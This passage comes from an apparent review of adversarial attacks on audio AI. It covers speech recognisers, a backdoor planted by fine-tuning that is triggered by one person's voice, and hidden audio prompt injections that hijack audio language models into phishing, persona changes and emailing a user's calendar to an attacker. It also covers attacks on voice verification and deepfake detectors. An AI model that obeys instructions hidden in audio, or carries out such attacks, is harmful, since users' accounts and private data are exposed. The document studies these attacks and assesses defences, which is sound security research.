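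| Perturbation's peak relative to the speech | Success on DeepSpeech | Success on the WaveNet recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| −38 dB | 72% | 27% |
| −36 dB | 80% | 31% |
| −32 dB | 89% | 42% |
| −30 dB | 88% | 63% |

The paper doesn't report how much random noise of the same loudness affected the WaveNet recogniser, so part of the effect might have nothing to do with DeepSpeech.

Targeted attacks transfer much less. Raina and colleagues tried the muting sounds for the tiny and medium versions of Whisper on other sizes, in six combinations, and none produced an empty transcript for any recording. They argue that each model represents the end marker differently because it has no real sound, unlike a word such as "hello", whose sound every model has to learn. They could mute two models with one sound by including both in the search, but this didn't work for every combination. A sound computed against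 the English-only tiny, base and small versions muted tiny and base about 99% of the time but never muted small.

Making a model transcribe a recording incorrectly is easier than making it produce a chosen sentence. Many changes to a recording will spoil its transcript, and some of them are likely to affect several models. Only a few will produce the chosen sentence, and those depend on details that differ from model to model. Most of Pizarro and colleagues' targeted recordings stopped working even when the only change was to store the same Whisper model's numbers in a different format.

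*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues that whether an attack transfers from one model to another may depend more on how robust the perturbation is than on how similar the models are. The CommanderSong attackers added random noise during their search, and some of their songs transferred from Kaldi to the commercial recogniser iFlytek. A perturbation fitted too closely to DeepSpeech might fail on other models because it exploits quirks of DeepSpeech.

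This is plausible because a sound with the main features of a spoken command should affect any speech recogniser. But the more a perturbation resembles real speech, the more likely people are to notice it. The conspicuous attacks on commercial services fit this pattern.

### Speech that people understand and machines do not

An attacker who only wants to spoil a transcript may need neither queries nor a substitute model. In *Audio Adversarial Examples: Attacks Using Vocal Masks*, Tay, Ng and colleagues (2021) overlaid each recording with a reversed copy of itself, which they call a vocal mask. The mask has the same voice and frequencies as the speech it covers, so a recogniser cannot easily separate the two.

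They made the mask between 0 and 20 dB quieter than the speech and tested five recognisers of the time: DeepSpeech, Julius, Kaldi, wav2letter and a version of Sphinx. The table shows the share of words the recognisers got wrong.

| Level of the reversed copy | DeepSpeech | Average of five recognisers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reversed copy | 13% | 34% | 7% |
| −20 dB | 23% | 44% | 8% |
| −15 dB | 35% | 51% | 10% |
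| −10 dB | 63% | 69% | 28% |
| −5 dB | 82% | 84% | 36% |
| Same level as the speech | 103% | 101% | 77% |

At −15 dB, the listener barely lost any words while DeepSpeech's error rate nearly tripled. Tay and colleagues attribute this to people's ability to fill in missing speech from context, the effect Warren demonstrated with a cough. Their evidence on people is thin, though. Seven volunteers each transcribed 34 clips of just one of the seven types, so each human figure apparently comes from one person. Some of the recognisers were also poor even with no mask, when Julius got 76% of words wrong.

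In tests by Tay and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner's attack beat the team's own mask at −15 dB on all five recognisers, although the team says the mask did better. The results are also evidence that an attack made for one recogniser can transfer to others. Recordings altered to fool DeepSpeech raised the error rate of wav2letter from 16% to 28% and that of Sphinx from 35% to 85%, while a person still got only 10% of words wrong.

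### A weakness planted in advance

All these attacks exploit accidental weaknesses from training. An attacker who can alter the model before its users get it can instead plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give an output the attacker chose whenever a certain trigger is present and behave normally otherwise. In earlier audio backdoors, the trigger was usually something the attacker had to add to the sound, such as an ultrasonic signal or birdsong.

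*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, October 2026) describes a backdoor triggered by one person's natural voice. The attacker must be able to fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on new examples. The attacker could be an insider, a compromised supplier or someone who has tampered with a later stage of training. The attacker also needs public recordings of the target, and two minutes were enough. Once the model is in use, the attacker needs no access to the sound.

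The training has two phases. The model first learns to tell 251 speakers apart while its training on transcription continues. It then learns from a mixture of other people's speech with correct transcripts and the target's speech with false ones. Krčo and colleagues added 18 minutes of cloned speech to the two minutes of real speech, but tested the backdoor only on real recordings the model had not encountered.

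The main target was the actor Judi Dench. Whisper's medium version transcribed 90.2% of her clips as "I am hacked", along with 1.7% of other people's clips. In the same test, Parakeet did this for 97.0% of her clips and none of the others. With four other actors as targets, the attack on Whisper succeeded only 50% to 68% of the time. Voices similar to the target's sometimes triggered the attack too. When the target was Naomi Watts, the closest voices triggered it in 10.9% of clips.

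A backdoor can also make subtler changes. One version added or removed a "not" to reverse the meaning of what the target said, and worked on 35% of suitable clips. Another inserted an instruction to transfer 5,000 dollars into 93.2% of transcripts of the target's speech. Krčo and colleagues gave some of these transcripts to AI agents with access to a simulated bank, and the agents made the transfer in 48% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. One of the models was GPT-4o, which was old by late 2026. The paper's abstract gives slightly higher figures for both the insertions and the transfers.

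Looking for suspicious sounds would not reveal this backdoor, because the target's speech is unaltered, and the transcript contains no trace of the trigger. But planting the backdoor made Whisper worse at ordinary transcription. On one set of recordings not used in the training, its word error rate rose from 6.7% to 13.2%. An operator who compared it with the original model would probably notice the difference. Parakeet's error rate rose by less than two percentage points on every set.

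Further fine-tuning on clean speech almost removed the backdoor from Whisper, reducing the attack's success rate to at most 2.3%, even when the new data did not include the target. It was less effective on Qwen2.5-Omni, an audio language model. In tests with two targets, fine-tuning the smaller version of this model on parliamentary speeches reduced the attack's average success rate only from 46.5% to 32.5%.

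## Commands hidden in audio for language models that listen

Some audio language models can search the web, send email or operate other software for the user. Someone who alters a recording may therefore control what such a model does, as well as what it writes.

### How sound enters a language model

The first voice assistants based on language models were chains of separate programs. A recogniser turned speech into text, the language model wrote a reply, and a synthesiser read it aloud. This was slow, and the transcript left out information such as tone of voice, so newer models take in the sound directly.

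A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers called an embedding. To process sound, the model needs embeddings for sound too. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, distinguish three ways of producing them:

- With discrete tokens, software computes features for each short stretch of sound and replaces them with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. The entries work like extra words in the model's vocabulary. SpeechGPT has 1,000 of them, and GLM-4-Voice has more than 16,000.
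- With continuous features, an encoder turns the sound into vectors, and a further network called an adapter converts these into the same form as text embeddings. This keeps more acoustic detail because nothing is rounded to a codebook entry. Qwen2-Audio works this way, with an encoder taken from Whisper.
- Hybrid models, such as Kimi-Audio, combine the two.

The model computes its reply from the sound, the user's words and the developer's instructions together. The sound is data if a user uploads a meeting recording and types "summarise this", and an instruction if the user speaks the request. One recording can contain both.

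The model relies only on its training to tell these roles apart. If someone in the meeting says "delete tomorrow's appointments", the model should mention this in the summary, but it might delete the appointments instead. An attacker doesn't need audible words, because every part of the sound affects the reply. A perturbation in a piece of music can push the model towards a chosen response, just as it can push a recogniser towards a chosen transcript.

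### Attacks on the model and attacks on its user

In an audio jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get content that the model's developers trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, a third party plants an instruction in material that the model was only meant to process, and the user is the victim. Injection is harder because the attacker controls only the recording, doesn't know what the user will ask about it, and has to avoid making the user suspicious. But a successful attack can exploit the user's accounts and files.

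In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) gave the first demonstration of commands hidden in audio, using a small open model called PandaGPT. They noted that even a chatbot with no internet access is vulnerable, because a user may give it an audio clip received by email.

Adding a spoken instruction to the clip did not work on PandaGPT. Making the clip's embedding match that of a written instruction was also impractical, because different networks produce the audio and text embeddings and PandaGPT compresses a whole recording into one vector the size of a single text token. Bagdasaryan and colleagues instead searched for a perturbation that made the model output a chosen text, much as Carlini and Wagner had done with DeepSpeech.

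In one example, PandaGPT answered a question about a perturbed sound with a phishing message. In another, the perturbation made its first reply include a promise to follow the attacker's instruction to keep mentioning Italy. A chatbot processes its earlier replies when writing the next one, so this promise affected the rest of the conversation. PandaGPT could still answer questions about the original sound.

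Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave a few examples and did not measure a success rate. They did not limit how loud the perturbation could be, and the user could read the planted instruction in the first reply.

### How AudioHijack works

AudioHijack, an attack by Chen and colleagues, also aims to control the model's reply, but it has to work whatever the user asks. The attacker knows the model's parameters and can alter a recording before the user submits it, but they cannot see or change the user's request. The altered audio could reach the model through, for example, an online video, the attacker's own voice in a meeting that an assistant is transcribing, or a file that an AI agent fetches by itself.

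The attack combines three goals in one objective:

$$\min_{\hat x}\;\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\ell(M(\hat x,c),\,r)\big]+\alpha\,\lVert\hat x-x*h_0\rVert_2+\beta\,\max\{\kappa-W,\,0\}$$

*x* is the original recording and x̂ is the altered one. *M*(x̂, *c*) is the model's reply when the user makes request *c*, and *r* is the reply the attacker wants. The first term averages the penalty for replies that differ from *r* over many requests. The second term keeps the altered recording close to the original with some echo added by a room impulse response, *h*₀. The third applies when *W*, the share of the model's attention on the recording, is below a minimum κ. Attention here means the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The constants α and β balance the terms.

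Models that use discrete tokens pose a problem for the gradient. A slight change to the sound usually leaves the nearest codebook entry the same, and a slightly larger one can switch it abruptly, so there is no smooth slope to follow. AudioHijack uses the real tokens to compute the model's reply. To compute the gradient, it pretends that the model received a weighted mixture of all the entries:

$$w_k=\frac{\exp\big((-d_k+g_k)/T\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((-d_j+g_j)/T\big)}$$

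The weight of entry *k* depends on its distance *d*<sub>k</sub> from the sound's features, a random number *g*<sub>k</sub> and a temperature *T*. The published formula takes the logarithm of a negative number, apparently by mistake. Without the random numbers, two entries at distances 1 and 2 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, and 0.52 and 0.48 at the temperature of 10 that Chen and colleagues used. Small changes in the sound shift the weights smoothly, which gives the search a direction to follow.

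The attention term is meant to make the attack work when the attacker does not know the request in advance. Chen and colleagues noticed that when an attack failed on a new request, the model had put more attention on the request and less on the recording. They therefore optimised each recording over 100 requests and added a penalty whenever the recording received less than 1.5% of the attention.

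Most of the benefit comes from optimising each recording for many requests. On Mistral's Voxtral Mini, recordings optimised for a single request succeeded on 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on the target, while recordings optimised for many succeeded on more than 77%. The attention term raised the success rate of the many-request recordings by 1 to 14 percentage points.

AudioHijack disguises its perturbation by filtering the recording instead of adding a separate sound. It divides the recording into frames of about 0.2 seconds and convolves each with its own short filter, which starts out as a real room's impulse response. The search then adjusts the filters. The resulting changes follow the energy of the speech or music, so they resemble reverberation instead of hiss.

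Chen and colleagues measured signal-to-noise ratios of about 29 to 30 dB with this approach, compared with 22 to 27 dB for a conventional perturbation. But they compared their recordings with an echoing version of the original, so these figures don't count the echo as noise. They also ran no listening test. The technology news site Futurism described the sounds as undetectable to the human ear, but the study does not establish that, and a listener might well hear the echo without finding it suspicious.

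### Results on 13 models

Chen and colleagues tested altered recordings on 13 open models. The recordings made models misbehave in six ways: claiming that they could not hear the audio, refusing ordinary requests, stating falsehoods, passing on phishing links, adopting a different persona and misusing tools. Average success rates on requests not used in the search were between 79% and 96%.

For the five kinds that don't involve tools, average success rates ranged from 84% to 94%. The 13,000 trials used only 130 altered recordings, each tried with 100 new requests, so they are much better evidence of how success varies across requests than across recordings. SpeechGPT was the exception, with success rates of 15% to 42%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its codebook of only 1,000 entries, which gives an attacker fewer ways to influence the model.

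Success also depends on the recording's length. With a 7.5-second recording, the success rate on Voxtral Mini fell as low as 63% for some targets. In another test, the researchers altered 15 seconds of a longer recording to make Google's small Gemma 3n model answer that it heard nothing. This worked 97% of the time in a one-minute recording and 58% of the time in a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording raised the rate to 89%.

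### From a wrong transcript to a wrong action

A person who reads a wrong transcript may notice the mistake before acting on it. When a model can use tools, an attacker only has to make it write a command that names a tool and gives the details the tool needs, such as an email address. Other software then runs the command with the user's permissions.

Three of the 13 models could use tools, and Chen and colleagues gave them web search, file download, calendar and email. The table shows how often the attack led to the intended action with the right details. Ranges cover two wordings of the target reply.

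| Unauthorised action | Ultravox | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a web search chosen by the attacker | 99–100% | 91–92% | 91–96% |
| Download a file from the attacker's address | 86–100% | 78–83% | 89–95% |
| Read the user's calendar and email it to the attacker | 95% | 83% | 59% |

The last action is the most serious because it combines access to private information with a way to send it out. The attack worked less well on Voxtral Mini, which often prompted the user to confirm before sending the email. A confirmation step can stop the attack even if the model doesn't detect it, but not if the user approves without reading.

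AudioHijack hides the sound, but the model's reply still contains the attacker's text. A user who reads the reply may realise that something is wrong, but the software may already have sent the email by then.

### The tests on Microsoft and Mistral models

Chen and colleagues also sent altered recordings to three commercial models through the companies' interfaces. They made all the recordings with downloadable models. Two of the targets, Phi-4-Multimodal on Microsoft's Azure service and Mistral's Voxtral Mini, were closely related to those models. The third, Voxtral Small, has the same audio encoder as Voxtral Mini but a different language model.

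| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Azure) | Voxtral Mini | Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it cannot hear | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

For these tests, Chen and colleagues picked attempts that had already succeeded on the downloadable models, so an attacker's overall success rate would be lower. They also defined the tools themselves and did not test finished products or devices. The commercial tests sent the audio directly to the models, unlike the scenario that opened Futurism's article, in which a video playing in the background takes over a nearby smart speaker.

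These attacks are limited because they require a model's parameters, but a company that releases one version of a model for download gives attackers a version to develop attacks on. The results for Voxtral Small show that an attack can partly carry over even when the language model is different. Phishing links carried over worst, probably because one wrong character breaks a link.

Chen and colleagues reported their findings to both companies. Microsoft thanked them in a statement to the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, which Futurism reprinted. The company said that the study had tested "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself" and that developers can add further layers of protection when they build applications. Microsoft described the tests accurately, but its response left much of the protection to those developers and announced no change to the model. Mistral did not respond to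 the magazine.

### The defences Chen and colleagues tried

Warning the model about hidden instructions, with examples in its prompt, reduced the attacks' success rate by less than 7 percentage points for four of the six kinds of misbehaviour. Asking the model to check whether its reply matched the user's request caught only 28% of attacks and raised false alarms on 4% of ordinary recordings. This check almost never caught attacks that made the model refuse a request or falsely claim it could not hear audio, since these look like normal replies.

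Other defences tested whether the model's output changed unusually easily when the input was altered. Hiding some of the audio tokens and measuring the change in output gave error rates of 21% to 36%, at the setting where missed attacks and false alarms were equally common. Distorting the sound itself, using methods from an earlier defence called WaveGuard, did little better than guessing. Chen and colleagues had to replace WaveGuard's usual measure, which compares transcripts, so this result does not show how well WaveGuard protects a speech recogniser.

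The best defence was a simple classifier that detected the shift in attention the attack relies on. It caught 93% of altered recordings, and 98% of the recordings it flagged were real attacks. Chen and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, by lowering the minimum share of attention from 1.5% to 1%. The classifier caught only 69% of these attacks, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. The defence also needs access to the model's internal workings, so a developer who only rents the model through an interface could not normally use it.

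### Sounds played aloud

Before Chen and colleagues' study, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues had attacked Qwen2-Audio on behalf of a third party, using sounds played through the air. They described the attack in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), which appeared at the EACL computational linguistics conference in 2026. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe the 2023 demonstration as the only earlier study of prompt injection through sound.

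They computed short noises, two or four seconds long, that made Qwen2-Audio output "Hey Qwen" or the same phrase followed by a request to delete calendar events or send money. As files, these worked every time. For the test over the air, they played the noise on a laptop, recorded it with an iPhone and gave the recording to the model. Success depended on which disturbances they had simulated during the search:

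| Disturbances simulated during the search | Success over the air |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Shifts in time | 0% |
| Shifts in time and background noise | 0% |
| Shifts in time and missing frequency bands | 70% |
| All three | 100% |

Removing random frequency bands made the most difference. It prevents the attack from depending on a few frequencies that a particular loudspeaker or microphone might weaken. The noises also worked when the developer instructed Qwen2-Audio to ignore background noise.

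The percentages come from ten replies for each setting, and Sadasivan and colleagues do not report the distance between the laptop and the phone. They counted a reply as a success if the model wrote the phrase. Qwen2-Audio was not controlling a calendar or a bank account, and a real assistant might have a separate wake-word detector or ask for a password.

Either of two simple processing steps reduced the attack's over-the-air success to zero. One changed the recording's sampling rate by 20% in either direction, and the other passed the recording through EnCodec. Sadasivan and colleagues expect attackers to prepare for such steps by simulating them too. CodecAttack later simulated ordinary compression for this purpose.

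### Attacking only the encoder

Many audio language models reuse a public encoder, often Whisper's, even when the rest of the model is secret. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, looked for a universal perturbation using nothing but the encoder. They synthesised a spoken command, *s*, and searched for a sound that would make the encoding of any recording resemble the encoding of the command:

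$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\Big(1-\cos\big(E(x+\delta)_t,\,E(s)_t\big)\Big)\right]\quad\text{such that}\quad\max_i|\delta_i|\le 0.02$$

*E* is the encoder, and *N* is the number of vectors it produces. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so the penalty is zero when each vector from the altered recording points in the same direction as the corresponding vector from the command. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found it impractical to make a sound's embedding match that of a written instruction. Ziv and colleagues avoided this by matching one sound to another.

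One perturbation was computed for each of three commands and tested on speech from people not included in the search. On Qwen2-Audio, the average success rate was 92.6% for "unlock the door", 91.5% for "I will delete your data" and 72.8% for "Hey Qwen". Random noise with the same peak limit never worked. The search ran 3.7 times as fast as a search through the whole model and used half the memory.

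Ziv and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the transcript matched the command, so they did not show that a model would act on it. They also tested only one model and gave it the audio as files. Their claim that the method threatens secret models built on public encoders is plausible but untested. Developers often keep training an encoder after adopting it, and targeted perturbations can fail after changes much smaller than that, as the tests of Whisper in different number formats showed.

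Altered sound can also cause errors in models that process video and text alongside it. In *SoundBreak* (2026), Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues attacked four such models using untargeted perturbations to the soundtrack, with success rates of up to 96%. The unaltered video did not reliably protect the models. The attacks also worked in simulated rooms but transferred poorly between models. Hussain and colleagues call the distortion low, but their limit of 0 dB allows the perturbation to have as much energy as the original sound.

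### Commands spoken over the user

An attacker may not need a model's parameters if the command only has to be hard for people to understand. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) overlaid the user's speech with a second voice giving a different command. They disguised the command in ten ways, including ultrasound, distortion and translation into a foreign language, and tested 11 models with simulated tools.

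On average, the models followed the attacker's command 49% of the time. Translated commands succeeded in 72% of attempts and whispered ones in 6%. Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable model, at 69%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the least, at 27%. But without any attack, Flash-Lite carried out 42% of users' requests correctly, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Flash-Lite may have resisted attacks partly because it often fails to follow spoken instructions.

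Liu and colleagues also built a defence that separates overlapping voices and blocks a command if it seems to come from a second speaker. It reduced the success rate of translated commands to 29%, but it also blocked 35% of legitimate requests made with a meeting in the background.

### Reporting sounds that are not there

An audio language model can also give a wrong answer because someone in the recording says something false. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) added a synthetic voice to the start of recordings of everyday sounds and music. The voice might say that it had just heard a dog barking, although the recording contained no dog. Unlike a hidden command, these words are audible to people. The model fails by relying on the claim without checking it against the rest of the sound.

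Seth and colleagues compared this with false premises in written questions. In both versions, the leading question assumed that the missing sound was present. For example, a written leading question asked how often the dog barked. The direct written question asked whether the sound was present, while the direct spoken question asked for a description of everything in the recording. The table shows how often models accepted the false premise when the missing sound would have been plausible in the scene.

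| Model | Direct question, text only | Direct question, with spoken claim | Leading question, text only | Leading question, with spoken claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-AQA | 80.1% | 10.5% | 77.6% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28.3% | 94.6% | 79.2% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 21.4% | 47.9% | 86.0% | 95.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 15.6% | 58.2% | 89.0% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.0% | 38.8% | 71.1% | 79.7% |
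| GPT-4 Audio | 64.3% | 96.3% | 90.7% | 95.9% |

(The paper's running text gives somewhat different figures for Audio Flamingo 3.)

Seth and colleagues conclude that false claims in audio are substantially more effective than those in text. Most of their table supports this, but R1-AQA did far better on the direct question when the claim was spoken. A spoken claim also made Qwen2.5-Omni and GPT-4 Audio less likely to accept a leading question when the sound did not fit the scene. The comparison is also uneven because one direct question asks about a particular sound and the other asks for a full description. The clearer result is that leading questions in text fooled every model at least 71% of the time when the sound fit the scene.

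Qwen2.5-Omni gave the recording less attention when it answered leading questions than when it answered direct ones. This suggests that it relied more on the wording of the leading questions, whereas AudioHijack works by drawing the model's attention to the recording.

Telling Qwen2.5-Omni to think step by step did not help with leading questions. When the claim appeared only in the text, its error rate for plausible sounds rose from 79.2% to 86.9%. Fine-tuning on pairs of good and bad answers cut that rate to 40.2%. When the recording also contained the spoken claim, the same training reduced the error rate only from 96.7% to 86.6%.

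## Fooling systems that identify voices, songs and sounds

Many listening systems classify or match recordings instead of transcribing them. A bank's phone line may check whether the caller is the account holder, a video site checks uploads for copyrighted music, and a deepfake detector estimates whether a voice is synthetic. Such a system usually reduces the recording to a single score and compares that score with a threshold.

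Moving a score past a threshold is easier than making a system transcribe a chosen sentence, because many different sounds can produce the needed score, while every part of the sentence has to be right. If the service reveals the score, the attacker can also see after each query whether the last change helped.

An operator who sets a stricter threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine users. Researchers often summarise this trade-off with the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the share of impostors accepted equals the share of genuine users rejected. A perfect system has an EER of 0%, and guessing gives 50%.

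### How a system compares two voices

Speaker verification checks whether a recording comes from the person it is supposed to come from. When a customer enrols, a neural network turns a sample of their speech into a vector, a list of typically a few hundred numbers that reflects the voice and ignores the words. The system stores this vector, *e*. At each login it computes a vector *F*(*x*) from the new recording *x* and accepts the speaker if the two point in similar enough directions:

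$$S(x)=\cos\big(F(x),e\big)=\frac{F(x)\cdot e}{\lVert F(x)\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert}\;\ge\;\theta$$

The threshold θ has to allow for colds, moods and different microphones, so it can be low. Hwang, Liu and colleagues tested five openly available models in *Scores Know Bob's Voice* (2026). If they measure distance as one minus the cosine, as their formulas suggest, the EER threshold for one model is a cosine of about 0.34, so two vectors can be about 70 degrees apart and still count as the same person. This threshold still separates most speakers, because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually close to 90 degrees apart, but it gives an attacker a wide range of vectors to aim for.

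An adversarial perturbation moves the vector towards the victim's, while a person still hears the original speaker. An attacker who knows the network can compute the gradient of the score directly. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* describes one such attack that succeeded 98% of the time when the audio was fed in as a file and 50% when it was played over the air.

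### FakeBob

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, showed that an attacker can do this without the model's parameters. Their attack, FakeBob, solves a short problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\max\{\theta-S(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\}\quad\text{such that}\quad\max_i|\delta_i|\le\epsilon$$

The first expression is how far the score falls short of the threshold θ, and κ is an optional safety margin above the threshold. The attacker knows neither θ nor the gradient. FakeBob estimates θ by raising the score until the system first accepts a recording. At each step, it estimates the gradient by submitting 50 copies of the recording, each with different random noise, and comparing their scores.

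FakeBob succeeded in 99% of attempts against two older types of verifier in Kaldi, at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 31 dB. It needed an average of roughly 4,200 queries for one type and 1,950 for the other. However, these verifiers were lenient and already accepted 10% to 11% of unaltered recordings from impostors. The result against Talentedsoft, a commercial Chinese system, is more convincing because that system wrongly accepted only 0.15% of impostors. All 100 attacks on it succeeded, with an average of at most 2,500 queries.

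Microsoft's Azure service resisted FakeBob much better because it returned a decision and a rough confidence level instead of a score. Chen and colleagues had to build their recordings against one of the Kaldi systems and hope they would also fool Azure. When Azure had to pick the speaker from a group of five or reject the voice, 26% of the recordings passed as the intended person. When it had to verify one person speaking a set phrase, it refused 190 of 200 recordings as too noisy and accepted one of the other ten. The paper reports this as a 10% success rate, but only one of the 200 attempts succeeded.

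Distance also makes attacks less likely to succeed. In a quiet room, FakeBob always fooled one of the Kaldi systems from up to 1 metre away, but succeeded only 70% of the time at 2 metres, 40% at 4 metres and 10% at 8 metres. At 8 metres the system also rejected 32% of genuine speech.

Listeners reported noise in 84.8% of the altered recordings that worked when played aloud, compared with 20.2% of those that failed and 10.7% of unaltered recordings. The 84.8% figure is based on only three recordings. In a separate test, listeners judged an altered and an unaltered recording of one person to be the same speaker 54.6% of the time, compared with 53.7% for two unaltered recordings. The alterations therefore hardly affected whether people heard the same speaker, but people were not very good at this task even with unaltered recordings.

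### Searching through voices instead of samples

FakeBob needs thousands of queries because it has to adjust tens of thousands of audio samples separately. Hwang and colleagues retrained a speech synthesiser so that a speaker vector determines the voice it produces, and a small change in the vector has a predictable effect on a verifier's score. The attacker then adjusts the vector instead of 48,000 samples, and needs no recording of the victim.

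They compared this with a FakeBob-like search over the samples that had no loudness limit. Percentages in the table are success rates, and the other figures are average numbers of queries.

| Method | EER threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Search over samples | 6,300 queries | 13,600 queries |
| Search over voices | 300 queries | 800 queries |
| One-step version, always 50 queries | 62–92% success | 17–60% success |

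Both searches eventually succeeded in every attempt against all five models. The one-step version uses 50 scores to estimate where the victim's vector lies, without adapting its queries along the way, then synthesises one recording.

This is no longer an adversarial example in the usual sense, because the result does not have to sound like any original recording. It may not be a good voice clone either, since Hwang and colleagues tested whether the models accepted the voice, not whether people who knew the victim would. They also have no results for commercial services, because the major providers restricted such tests by early 2025 and the researchers asked for permission but did not get it.

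The result helps attackers wherever they can obtain the system's scores. Hwang and colleagues note that a service may send a score to the app even if the screen shows only "accepted" or "rejected", and that someone who controls the phone can read scores from its memory. But a service that locks an account after a few failed attempts would stop even the 50-query version of the attack.

### Detecting synthetic speech

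A bank can also run a detector that rejects synthetic voices before the verifier compares them. Developers train the detector, a neural network, on genuine and synthetic speech, and it learns whatever features separate the two in the training data. Some of those features have little to do with the voice. *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack that fooled four detectors about 82% of the time by altering only background noise and silent passages.

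ASVspoof, a series of public challenges, is the main test of such detectors. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the fifth edition, in which 53 teams took part. The main test set has about 139,000 genuine and 542,000 synthetic recordings, some of them compressed with codecs such as MP3, Opus and EnCodec or sent through a simulated phone network. Seven of the 16 kinds of fake include a crafted filter meant to fool the detector, the verifier or both. Many entries performed well, but they did worse when recordings had crafted filters or were compressed by neural networks.

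The detector entered in *ASASVIcomtech* (2024) had an equal error rate of 1.17% on uncompressed recordings and 5.02% overall. A later detector, in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026), had a rate of 3.60% overall. Its rate varied little between codecs but ranged from 0.48% to 7.74% across kinds of fake. Both detectors did worst on an ordinary synthetic voice without a crafted filter.

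Commercial detectors now score better still. A vendor's paper, *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), cites an academic leaderboard on which four competitors have EERs between 0.38% and 0.79% on the ASVspoof 5 test data. But developers have had time to study those fakes, and recordings from elsewhere can be much harder to classify. In *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters*, Alavi (2026) measured an EER of 0.5% for a standard detector on test data from the same collection as its training data, and 11.0% on real-world recordings.

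A detector with a low EER can still raise many false alarms. If one call in 1,000 is fake and the detector makes both kinds of mistake 1% of the time, it will flag about ten genuine callers for every fake it catches. The main measure in ASVspoof 5 partly accounts for this by penalising detectors nearly twice as heavily for rejecting genuine speech as for accepting a fake. Wang and colleagues note that a real operator has to set the threshold in advance, while the EER uses a threshold chosen after the answers are known.

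### When genuine speech looks fake

Ordinary processing can make a detector mistake a genuine recording for a synthetic one. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) reports that one detector had near-perfect accuracy on every kind of fake in ASVspoof 5 but did poorly overall because it misjudged compressed genuine speech.

Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed (2026), in *Proteus*, found the same weakness in the detector that their company, Resemble AI, sells. Their software applied sequences of everyday effects, such as echo, noise and compression, to four genuine and four synthetic recordings. It discarded 72% of the 17,405 results because the words or the voice had changed too much. Among the rest, the 100 largest changes in score all came from genuine recordings. Artificial reverberation followed by Opus compression changed the score of one genuine recording by 0.99 on a scale from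 0 to 1, enough to change the verdict from genuine to fake. The researchers suspect that the detector responds to this degradation as if it were the glitches of early speech synthesisers.

Eight recordings are too few to estimate how often this happens. The result is more useful to someone who wants to dismiss an authentic recording as a deepfake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend, than to a fraudster who needs a fake to pass as real. The company adds the effects that its software finds to the detector's training data and then repeats the search.

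### Fakes altered to pass as genuine

Crafted noise can make deepfake detectors mistake fake speech for real and real speech for fake. In *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025), a single step along the gradient raised detectors' average equal error rate (EER) to 62%, and repeated steps raised it to 87%. An EER above 50% means that a detector tends to rate fakes as more genuine than real speech, so reversing its verdicts would make it more accurate. Even without an attack, one detector was unreliable, with an EER that ranged from 5% to 36% across five datasets.

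The filters in ASVspoof 5 change the sound more simply. *Malafide* (2023) introduced an attack that computes one short filter and convolves every fake with it, much as a room's impulse response changes all speech in that room:

$$\min_h\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell\big(f(h*x),\,\text{genuine}\big)\big]$$

Here *x* is a fake recording, *h* is the filter, *f* is the detector and ℓ is the penalty for any verdict other than "genuine". The filter only changes how strongly each frequency comes through, so it can leave the words and the voice recognizable. But a filter that is too long spoils the voice, and the speaker verifier then rejects the recording.

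In *Malafide*'s tests, a detector built on a self-supervised speech model, which had first learned from large amounts of unlabelled speech, withstood filters made for other detectors. Alavi attacked a detector of this type with filters made for it, raising the EER from 0.5% to 14.0% on the familiar test data and from 11.0% to 37.2% on real-world recordings. The attacker had full access to the detector and no limit on how unnatural the result could sound, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to what a fraudster could expect.

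Alavi also tried to make the detector more resistant by changing its training. The table shows EERs on the real-world recordings.

| Training | No attack | Crafted filter |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.0% | 37.2% |
| With random filters | 13.2% | 36.7% |
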